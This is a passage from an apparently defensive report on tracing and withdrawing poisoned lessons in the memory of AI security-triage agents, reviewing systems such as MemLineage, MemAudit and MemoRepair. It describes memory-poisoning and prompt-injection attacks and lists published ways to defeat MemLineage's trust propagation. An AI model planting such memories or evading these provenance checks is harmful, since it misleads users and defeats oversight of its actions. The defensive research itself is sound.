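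Existing agents often keep the weaker links or none. The simulated characters in *Generative Agents* stored pointers to the records the model had cited. ExpeL's instructions told the model not to mention individual trials, and a prompt in *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) similarly forbids explaining a rule by what the failed attempt did. Such instructions make lessons easier to reuse, but the software then has to store the links separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) argues for keeping the supporting cases so that people can inspect a lesson's assumptions when a new task differs from the original ones. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, but mostly through plain logs that don't show which items came from which.

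### Leaving out one case at a time

The most direct way to test whether a case caused a lesson is to write the lesson again without that case. In this invented example, the agent has recorded all five cases as benign, and the model writes the broad lesson "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign" from them. The model then rewrites the lesson five times, leaving out a different case each time.

| Case left out | Its script | Its change request | Lesson from the other four |
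|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed | Approved | Broad |
| 2 | Signed | Approved | Broad |
| 3 | Unsigned | None | Narrow |
| 4 | Signed | Approved | Broad |
| 5 | Signed | Approved | Broad |

The narrow lesson covers only signed scripts with an approved change request. Adding case 3 to the batch broadens the lesson, because those two conditions no longer fit every benign case and the model drops them.

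A single set of rewrites can mislead because a language model may write different lessons from the same input. Suppose the model writes the broad lesson 80% of the time when the batch includes case 3 and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The right pattern is then a broad lesson from every version of the batch that includes case 3, and not from the version that omits it. If the model writes one lesson for each of the six versions, including the full batch, the chance of getting this pattern is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If it writes ten lessons for each version, and the analyst counts a version as broad when at least six of its lessons are, the chance rises to about 84%.

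That takes 60 reflections instead of one, and a batch of 20 cases would take 210. An agent could reserve the test for lessons it uses to close many alerts or those that have already led to a mistake.

The test can also miss a cause. If the batch contained two false cases like case 3, leaving out either one would change nothing. Testing every pair in a batch of 20 would add 190 versions. And if the model was revising an older lesson that was already broad, the cause may be in an earlier batch.

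Case order also makes the result harder to interpret. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the last case had an especially large effect, and leaving out case 5 makes case 4 the last one. Replacing the omitted case with a routine one would keep the batch size and the positions of the other cases the same.

Even a clear result shows only that case 3 broadened the lesson, not that its verdict was wrong. A genuine emergency repair with an unsigned script could have had the same effect, so someone still has to reopen the case to check the verdict.

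### MemLineage: signed entries and recorded ancestry

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a less demanding approach that records possible causes as the agent writes. The system addresses an attack in which the agent reads an outsider's document, summarises it, and stores the summary under its own name. In a later session, the summary looks like the agent's own knowledge, so the agent may act on it.

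Each memory entry carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature covers the entry's text, its writer, the time, its trust level and the list of older entries it came from. Changing any of these makes the signature invalid.

The system also adds each entry to an append-only Merkle log. It computes a short fingerprint of every entry and combines the fingerprints, pair by pair, into a single value called the root. Changing earlier parts of the log would change the root, so anyone who had kept a copy of the old root could detect it. To delete an entry, the system adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion, and the original fingerprint stays in the log.

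The derivation graph links each new entry to the entries that were in the model's prompt when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to set it:

- Give every entry in the prompt a weight of 1.
- Have a second language model score each entry's influence.
- Read the writing model's internal attention values, which requires access to its weights. They leave tests of this method for later.

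The first method records which cases were supplied. The other two estimate influence, but they don't rerun the model with an entry removed, so they don't test causation.

Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry inherits the worst level among its sufficiently influential parents:

trust(new entry) = the highest trust(parent) among parents whose weight exceeds τ

Here τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose τ is 0.3 and a lesson has five parent cases, four trusted and one external. If the external case has a weight of 0.5, the lesson is external too. If its weight is 0.2, the lesson counts as trusted. The external label can pass down a chain of any length, as long as every link has a weight above τ.

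The agent can still read an untrusted entry. But when it tries to do something sensitive, such as sending money or running code, a gate outside the model checks which memories the action's details came from. The gate can refuse the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace a suspicious detail with one from an approved source. For a payment, the recipient might come from a trusted bill or a new user request, but not from an outsider's to-do list.

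### Tests, overhead and failures

The main tests used fixed scripts instead of a live model. Each cell below therefore shows the result of one check of the mechanism, not a success rate.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Bad entry under the agent's signature | Outsider's text that the agent summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
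| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The second row shows why signatures aren't enough. In the last two attacks, the agent itself signed the entry, so the signature is valid, and only the recorded ancestry shows that the entry came from the outsider's text.

Tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-codex summarised an external document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. It carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%. In six banking tasks, Ouyang and Hou made the agent trust workflow records that its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six tasks without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

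Blocking an attack didn't always let the agent finish the user's task. When the gate refused the attacker's payment, the agent completed two of the six banking tasks, the same as with no defence. When the gate replaced the attacker's payment details with details from the benchmark's answers, the agent completed four. In real use, a bank's software would have to supply those details from its records.

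Overhead was low. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a typical model call. If a second model sets the weights, each write needs an extra model call, which these figures exclude.

Proving that an entry is in the log may take longer than Ouyang and Hou suggest. They say the time grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so it should roughly double when the log grows from 16 entries to 256. In their measurements, it rose 18-fold, from 16 to 299 microseconds. If it kept rising in proportion to the log's size, a proof for a store of 10,000 closed cases would take about 12 milliseconds, which is still less time than a model call takes.

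They also published three ways to defeat the default settings:

- The agent writes an entry without recording the external parent. With no parent above the threshold, the rule treats the entry as trusted.
- The external parent's weight falls below the threshold while trusted parents keep high weights. With τ at 0.3, the harmful action went through at a weight of 0.2 but not at 0.5.
- The agent summarises a summary several times. If the second model scores the first link 0.9 and each later link 30% lower, the fifth scores 0.22, and the distrust stops there.

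Stricter settings blocked all three. One of these settings blocks any sensitive action that relies on a memory with no recorded parents. It also blocked one of four legitimate workflows, the one in which the user had saved an instruction directly.

Ouyang and Hou didn't test alert triage, where closing an alert would be the sensitive action. Their design would need changes, because nearly every investigation contains text an attacker could control, such as a command line. If every entry in the prompt got a weight of 1, nearly every lesson would count as external and so couldn't be used to close an alert. Rules for particular details, like those for payments, might work better. An agent could then close an alert based on a script's verified signature and a record in the change-request system, but not based on a justification typed into a command line.

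### Finding a cause after a missed attack

MemLineage records ancestry in advance, while *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful result that someone has already noticed. The method removes one retrieved memory, reruns the query, and checks whether the harm disappears. It repeats this for each retrieved memory and each harmful result to give each one a first score. A second score is based on whether a memory contradicts similar ones. The method combines the two scores, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, and deletes the memories with the highest totals.

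They tested it against MINJA, an attack carried out through ordinary queries, which OEP's researchers also used for comparison. In one task, planted memories made the agent give wrong answers to questions that mentioned food. In another, planted memories made it buy the attacker's product when a user wanted a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, auditing reduced attack success from 70% to 0% in the question task and from 83.3% to 0% in the shopping task, averaged over ten runs. Deleting the same number of memories at random didn't help in either task.

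Neither score was enough alone. With GPT-4o, attack success was still 32% on the questions and 48.3% on the shopping tasks when only the rerun test was used, and 46% and 47.2% when only the search for contradictions was used. The results also depended on how the two scores were weighted. When the rerun test's share was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, attack success after the audit was between 19% and 40% across all models and tasks. The near-perfect results may therefore not hold elsewhere. Tan and colleagues also give two different figures, 10% and 0%, for DeepSeek on the questions at the same level of poisoning.

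The method failed once false memories became common. On the questions, it worked when false memories made up 20% of the store, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time. On shopping, it stopped working somewhere between 15% and 24%. When several false memories support the same action, removing one leaves the others to cause it. A leave-one-out test has the same problem when there are two false cases.

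False cases might be rare across a triage store but still common among the cases that resemble one alert. The agent's own closures make this more likely, because each missed attack adds another matching case. The contradiction score may not help, because it could flag the few attacks the agent caught. A-MemGuard has the same weakness.

Tan and colleagues test stored memories but not the cases behind a lesson, so tracing a triage lesson to its source cases would take two stages. An analyst could first rerun the missed alert, removing one lesson from the prompt each time, to find the lesson that led to the closure. The analyst could then regenerate that lesson, leaving out one source case at a time, to see which cases made it too broad. Both stages depend on someone discovering the missed attack. In a similar example from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), annotators traced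 an unsafe disclosure to an instruction in persistent memory, which the intervening tool calls only carried out.

### Matching sentences to their sources

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of each sentence an agent writes by comparing meanings. It finds the most similar passage in each document the agent had read and picks the closest match. It uses the similarity score as its confidence in that source and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For example, it attributed one sentence 72% to the user's request and 28% to the model. The software runs alongside the agent, so it adds no model calls.

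The researchers tested the method on three models' answers to ten Chinese web questions, using 63 to 70 sentences from each model. It identified the right type of source (the user, the web or the model) for 66% to 79% of sentences. Comparing each sentence with every sentence in the documents was slower and less accurate, at 41% to 57%, because a long web page has many sentences that can match by accident. The method's accuracy on longer conversations was 55% to 63%. A language model helped write the reference labels, and the researchers left security uses out of scope.

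This method could help trace a false statement. If a lesson claims that a debugger is authorised for urgent fixes, a similarity search might find the command line where an attacker wrote that. The method is much less suited to tracing over-generalisation. The sentence "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign" would resemble all five cases in the earlier example about equally. Case 3 removed two conditions from the lesson, and a similarity search can't match missing words to a source.

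### What a lesson's record should hold

The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends storing each memory with its source, time, author, supporting evidence and history, along with how the agent transformed that evidence. The proposed record below adapts this to a triage lesson. Nobody has tested it in a SOC.

| Field | Example for the broad PowerShell lesson | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source cases | Supplied: 1–5. Cited: 1 and 4. Causal: 3, after ten repeats | Shows which investigations to reopen |
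| Origin of each piece of evidence | Signature check from the host, approval from the ticket system, stated purpose from the command line | Separates checked facts from text an attacker could write |
| Scope conditions | Admin tool only; no script, account or host | Shows which details of the cases the lesson dropped |
| Model and prompt version | The exact versions used for reflection | Allows a fair leave-one-out test later |
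| Approver | A named analyst, or "none" | Shows whether a person checked the lesson |
| Later verdicts | Each alert triaged with the lesson in the prompt, its verdict and any human review | Separates new evidence from the lesson's own effects |

The software should fill in most of these fields, because a model's account of its own sources shows only what it cites. Each revision of a lesson also needs its own identifier. Otherwise, a lesson that led to a verdict and was later revised because of that verdict would appear to be its own ancestor. Ding and colleagues note that derivation graphs are generally assumed to have no such loops.

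The last field exposes self-confirmation. If the record shows that the lesson was in the prompt for all 480 monthly closures in the earlier example, those closures no longer count as evidence for it, and only the five source cases remain. Of those, only case 3 supports closing alerts for unsigned scripts with no change request, and its verdict is wrong.

The field has to include every verdict reached with the lesson in the prompt, since a model can use a lesson without citing it. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that similarly keeps separate links for who wrote a poisoned memory and who read it. A verdict can later become independent evidence if an analyst reviews the alert without relying on the lesson.

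An agent could also collect independent evidence by withholding the lesson from a random 5% of matching alerts. With 600 matching alerts a month, that means 30 full investigations. If 3 of the 600 are attacks, the sample would include at least one of them in about one month in seven. If attackers start using the tool and 20 are attacks, the sample would include at least one in about two months in three. The agent would still have to recognise the attack without the lesson.

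### What a large vendor records

In June 2026, Microsoft described how it protects AI memory in M365 Copilot, which is an assistant for office work, not a triage agent. The company says that classifiers look for planted instructions and remove them before the assistant stores anything, and that a further check, designed to run on every explicit memory write, compares the write with what the user wanted.

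The assistant also logs each memory update, and SOC analysts can search for these events in Microsoft's security products. Microsoft's stated goal is to trace a memory from the content the assistant read, through what it stored, to its effect on later interactions, but it gives no test results. Its design principles include recording what changed, when, why and from where, which overlaps with several of the fields above. They also include having the assistant recheck a memory for relevance, age and tampering before using it.

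### Authentic records of staged activity

A signature proves who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is a fair account of what happened or that its conclusion is right. If an agent signs a mistaken verdict, the record will still pass a signature check.

Protecting case memory against tampering is still worthwhile, because an intruder who could edit it could plant cases directly. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the systems they reviewed. *MutMem* (2026) describes tamper protection as an active area of research and cites another memory system that, like MemLineage, links entries through their fingerprints.

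But an attacker who stages harmless activity, as described earlier, doesn't need to tamper with anything, so every signature is still valid. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that a known tool's output can be authentic and still reflect what an attacker fed into it. *MAP-Graph* (2026), which calculates trust from a memory's recorded ancestry, also doesn't try to judge from the text whether a memory is true.

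The origin field can still help an analyst judge how much independent support a lesson has. Ten cases from one account in a single afternoon provide much less support than ten from different administrators over several months. If the cases all came from one account, the analyst could limit the lesson to that account or wait for more evidence. But a patient attacker with several accounts could make the cases look more varied, and the analyst couldn't detect this from the record.

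## Withdrawing a false case and everything built on it

Suppose the analyst reopens case 3, the one with the unsigned script, and finds that the script was malicious. The analyst can quickly correct that verdict, but the correction doesn't change any lesson or later verdict already based on the case.

AI researchers worked on this kind of problem long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a program called a truth maintenance system. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the program marks each belief IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted) and records which other beliefs justify it. When an assumption fails, the program follows these records and marks the beliefs that depended on it OUT.

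A belief stays IN if it has another justification that still holds. This rule works in logic, where a belief means the same thing whatever supports it. But a language model writes a lesson from several cases at once, and each case can affect the wording. If one case turns out to be false, the rest may support only a narrower lesson than the one in memory. An agent therefore needs to be able to rewrite lessons as well as withdraw them. Researchers have built several systems that do parts of this, though none handled security alerts.

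### Withdraw first, then repair

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a repair method for agents that store summaries, tool results and skills. The method starts when someone deletes or corrects a stored item, or changes a tool the item relied on.

1. The software follows the derivation graph from the faulty item to all its descendants and withdraws them immediately. The agent can't use any of them during the repair.
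2. It decides how to repair each descendant. It can rerun an exact calculation, or have a model rewrite a summary or skill if enough valid sources remain. Anything it can't repair stays withdrawn.
3. It chooses which repairs to attempt. Each repair has a value *w* and a cost *c*, and the software looks for the set with the highest total of *w* − λ*c*, where λ sets how much cost matters. If one repair needs another, the set must include both.
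4. It repairs the chosen items in order, so that each item's sources are ready before the item itself.
5. It returns an item to use only if the item passes its checks and all the repaired items it depends on have passed theirs.

The main tests set λ to 0.3. A lesson with a value of 1 and a repair cost of 2 then scores 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so it is worth repairing. With a repair cost of 4, it would score −0.2, and the software would skip it unless a more valuable lesson depended on it.

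Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two collections of agent records, ToolBench (tasks that call software tools) and MemoryArena (long series of connected tasks). The table gives the share of potentially repairable descendants that returned to use, first when the software attempted every possible repair and then when it chose which to attempt. The last column gives the resources used for the chosen repairs as a fraction of those used for attempting them all.

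| Test and event | Attempt all repairs | Choose repairs | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, changed tool | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, changed tool | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

Attempting only selected repairs cut the cost by between a quarter and two fifths and lost few successful repairs. But more than half of the repairable items were not restored, even when the software tried every repair. Corrections restored far more items than deletions did, because a correction supplies a replacement for the faulty item. This suggests that an analyst should relabel case 3 as malicious rather than delete it.

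No faulty item stayed available after a MemoRepair run, whereas six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available. MemoRepair's result was to be expected, because the method withdraws everything that the graph connects to the faulty item, and the graph was complete in these tests.

An item also needs thorough checks before it returns to use. Checking only its format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only its results on test tasks gave a rate of 29.8%. Zhao and colleagues caution that even an item that passes all the checks may be wrong in some later situation.

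Withdrawing stored items does little if a company has also trained its model on them. In one test of an agent with a skill stored in the model's weights, repairing the memory alone raised suppression of the deleted content from 8.7% to 12.5%, while repairing both the memory and the weights raised it to 86.4%.

### Why a count of sources isn't enough

An easier approach is to keep any item that still has a valid source. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to remove private information from medical agents. Its formal definition of forgetting removes every descendant of a deleted record, but Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this would destroy items that other records also support. Their prototype instead keeps a reference count for each shared item, subtracts one when a source disappears, and removes the item when the count reaches zero. It marks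 reflections as outdated.

This invented example shows what reference counting would miss. As before, only cases 1 and 2 have signed scripts and approved change requests, and the agent wrongly recorded case 3 as benign. All three scripts ran under the IT service account. The agent wrote lesson A from case 3 alone and lesson B from all three cases, then merged A and B into lesson C.

| Lesson | Sources | Old wording | Repair | New wording |
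|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Case 3 | PowerShell from this admin tool is benign | Withdraw | None |
| B | Cases 1, 2 and 3 | Scripts that this tool runs under the IT service account are benign | Rewrite from cases 1 and 2 | Signed scripts that this tool runs under the IT service account are benign if they match an approved change request |
| C | Lessons A and B | PowerShell from this tool is benign, whichever account runs it | Rewrite from the new lesson B | Same as the new lesson B |

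When the analyst removes case 3, lesson A's count falls from 1 to 0, and the software deletes it. Lesson B's count falls from 3 to 2, so the software keeps it unchanged, even though it leaves out signatures and change requests only because case 3 had neither. Lesson C's count falls from 2 to 1, so the software keeps it too, and it still contains the rule from lesson A. Under reference counting alone, the agent would keep closing the same alerts.

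A prototype like the one from Wang and colleagues might do better than this, since it would probably treat lesson B as a reflection and mark it outdated. But someone would still have to write the narrower wording.

Following MemoRepair's order, the software would withdraw all three lessons at once, rewrite and check lesson B, and only then rewrite lesson C. The new lesson C would have one source and add nothing, so the agent could drop it as a duplicate.

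The new lesson B may still be too broad after the false case is removed, because models drop conditions from lessons even when all the lessons' sources are correct. Adding the corrected case 3 to the known attacks in the write gate sketched earlier can let the gate catch this.

### How much a withdrawal takes with it

The safest rule is to withdraw everything the model wrote after seeing the false case, whether or not the case seems to have influenced it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured what is lost by doing this. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, summarise long conversations between two people, and it wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. Of those turns, 35 contained invented secrets, such as a door code, and the researchers later asked the system to forget them.

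They assumed an attacker who had all the stored files and current encryption keys. Ordinary deletion left traces of all 35 secrets. Encrypting each item under its own key and destroying the keys for the 35 turns still left 22 exposed, because the model had copied them, or their topics, into its summaries. The researchers' method makes an item unreadable when any of its recorded sources becomes unreadable. Traces of 3 secrets survived when the system recorded only the three sources most similar to each memory. No traces survived when it recorded everything the model had seen, but the system had to erase 526 items instead of 56.

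A SOC's software should keep the false case and its descendants where people can read them but the agent can't use them, instead of erasing them, because analysts need them to find out which attacks the agent missed. The rule for finding descendants would be the same as for erasure, and it would catch the same number of items.

That number depends mostly on how many sources each memory has. If a memory has *f* original sources and each has a chance *p* of being withdrawn, the memory's chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. If 1% of the cases in a triage store prove false, a lesson drawn from 5 cases has a 95% chance of surviving, and one drawn from 100 has a 37% chance.

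Ameur and colleagues found that this formula predicted their results well. When a larger model summarised whole sessions and also read older summaries, memories had an average of about 180 original sources each, and forgetting a random 1% of turns erased 73.0% of the memories. When the same model read only four turns at a time, forgetting 1% of turns erased 3.8%. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) applies the same strict rule to chat assistants and also recommends showing the model only the most relevant earlier messages, so that fewer replies depend on any one of them.

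A triage agent that draws lessons from a large batch of cases can dilute a false case, but each lesson then has more sources that may later prove false. The number of sources grows further if the model reads older lessons when it writes new ones.

Rewriting can undo most of the loss. With session summaries, forgetting 1% of the turns cut the agent's answer-quality score from 27.8 to 13.8. After the model rewrote the affected sessions from the remaining turns, the score rose to 27.9. Rewriting 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. For a triage agent, someone should also test the rewritten lessons before the agent uses them to close alerts.

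Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious content in agents' memories in 310 scenarios involving office work, daily life and coding. They tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Where the content had stayed in memory, they asked the agent in general terms to repair its memory, without naming the content.

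On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of these cases, but they kept every required harmless memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, though this rate varied widely between combinations of agent, model and memory system. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, the OpenClaw agent did both in 93.3% of cases and the Hermes agent in 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each scenario once per combination, so small differences between the rates may be due to chance. The agents also had to find the malicious content themselves, whereas an analyst with a derivation graph could tell them exactly which items to withdraw.

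For a short period, a triage agent usually does less harm by withdrawing too much than too little, because the only result is that more routine alerts are investigated. This becomes a serious problem if the extra investigations fill the queue and analysts start to rush. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) suggests setting a limit in advance on how much a repair may harm a memory's other uses. For a SOC, this could be a maximum number of extra investigations per day.

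### Reopening the alerts closed under lesson A

Lesson A is the broad rule from the earlier examples, and the agent closed 480 alerts with it in one month. Those closures are descendants of the lesson too. Only about 2.4 of them were missed attacks in the quiet month, so it would be wrong to relabel them all as malicious, but they shouldn't stay labeled benign either, because the agent's reason for closing them no longer holds.

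Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built a system called Tether for a similar problem. Their simulated agent verifies software and other items before publishing them, and remembers the verdicts to avoid repeating the checks. If a digital signing key turns out to be compromised, every item that relied on it fails, but the agent's memory still lists those items as "passed". Tether records what each verdict depends on. When anything in that chain of dependencies fails, Tether shows the agent "unsettled" instead of "passed", and the agent checks again.

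With an ordinary memory of facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they relied on. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Cancelling all old verdicts after any failure was about as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

Two variations did slightly worse. The agent published 2.0% of the failed items when the researchers overwrote the stored verdicts instead of working out their status each time the agent read them, and 2.6% when they left the verdicts alone and showed the agent the records behind them. Both results support keeping the original record and changing only the status the agent reads.

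A triage system could likewise mark the 480 closures as "unsettled". Reflection would then skip them until someone reviewed them, so they could no longer support any lesson. The software would also withdraw other lessons the agent had written from them, such as one about scripts that run at night. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use a similar status, "needs verification", and keep the old text for questions about the past. In their tests on 300 questions, turning off the step that passes a change on to dependent memories raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

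In Tether's tests, a second check always gave the right answer. A second investigation of an alert can be wrong again, so the method of review matters. The order matters too, because reviewing all 480 closures would take 80 hours if each took an analyst ten minutes. The queue could start with closures that share a script, account or machine with case 3, followed by those involving scripts with no valid signature or approved change request, and then alerts on the company's most important machines. Closures whose logs will soon expire should move up the queue, because nobody can settle them without logs.

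Suppose this puts 40 closures at the front, which an analyst can review in under seven hours. A small random check would probably miss an attack among the other 440, so the agent could triage them all again without lessons A, B and C, and send anything suspicious to an analyst. If the agent misses 40% of attacks, its recheck alone would be weak evidence that a closure was correct.

Some effects can't be reversed. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that undoes an agent's actions where possible and logs the rest, such as a refund already sent, as irreversible. An analyst can reopen an alert, but can't recover data that an attacker stole while the alert was closed.

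### When the derivation graph is incomplete

Withdrawal depends on knowing which items were derived from which. Zhao and colleagues tested this by deleting links from MemoRepair's graph at random. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. Roughly the same would happen if a single chain of 19 links connected each affected item to the faulty source, because one missing link hides everything after it. Such a chain would break 1 − 0.99¹⁹ = 17% of the time with 1% of links missing, and 62% of the time with 5% missing.

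Tether had the same weakness. It worked well when users described an item's dependencies in the same conversation as the check. When users described them two verification sessions later, the agent published 22.1% of the affected items. Across the different timings, it published only 1 of 370 affected items whose dependency chain was complete, but 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. Wang and colleagues advise that an agent verify everything if its links may be incomplete and it can't tolerate a single failure.

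Recording the model's full prompt avoids many gaps, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that a record of what a model read only approximates what its output depends on. An agent may also have written many of its lessons before anyone started recording sources. An analyst would then need another way to look for lessons that might derive from the false case.

*TRACE* (2026) proposes a two-stage search. A model first scans memory broadly for items that a new fact might affect. A second step then checks each candidate against the original records and withdraws it only if there is a conflict, since a shared topic isn't enough. For case 3, the scan might return every lesson about the admin tool, and the second step would keep one that concerns only how to read the tool's logs.

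Dates can also narrow the search. If the agent stored case 3 on 10 March, the case can't have influenced any lesson that the agent last changed before then. The analyst could withdraw every lesson added or changed since then that closes alerts from the tool, and restore the 9 March versions if the system kept them. This would remove some good lessons, but it doesn't need links.

A third method applies the write gate's test to lessons already in memory. The analyst tests each lesson on the alert from case 3 and withdraws any lesson that makes the agent close that alert, regardless of the lesson's source. This would catch a copy of lesson A with no recorded source, but could miss a descendant that makes the agent close alerts about a different kind of attack. Nobody appears to have tried the date or alert test on a triage agent.

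The analyst should also confirm that the withdrawn lessons are no longer in use. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems by storing a cancelled policy with its replacement and then asking an ordinary question. None of the systems enforced the cancellation every time. In some cases, the system never recorded the cancellation. In others, it recorded the cancellation but didn't show it to the application, or showed it and returned the old policy anyway.

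Even with a complete graph, an analyst can trace only the descendants of cases known to be false. Ameur and colleagues point out that forgetting one message doesn't remove the same information from another message that repeats it. If an attacker also staged case 2, the new lesson B would still rest partly on the attacker's activity. Before rewriting lesson B, the analyst should check whether the people behind cases 1 and 2 really submitted those change requests.
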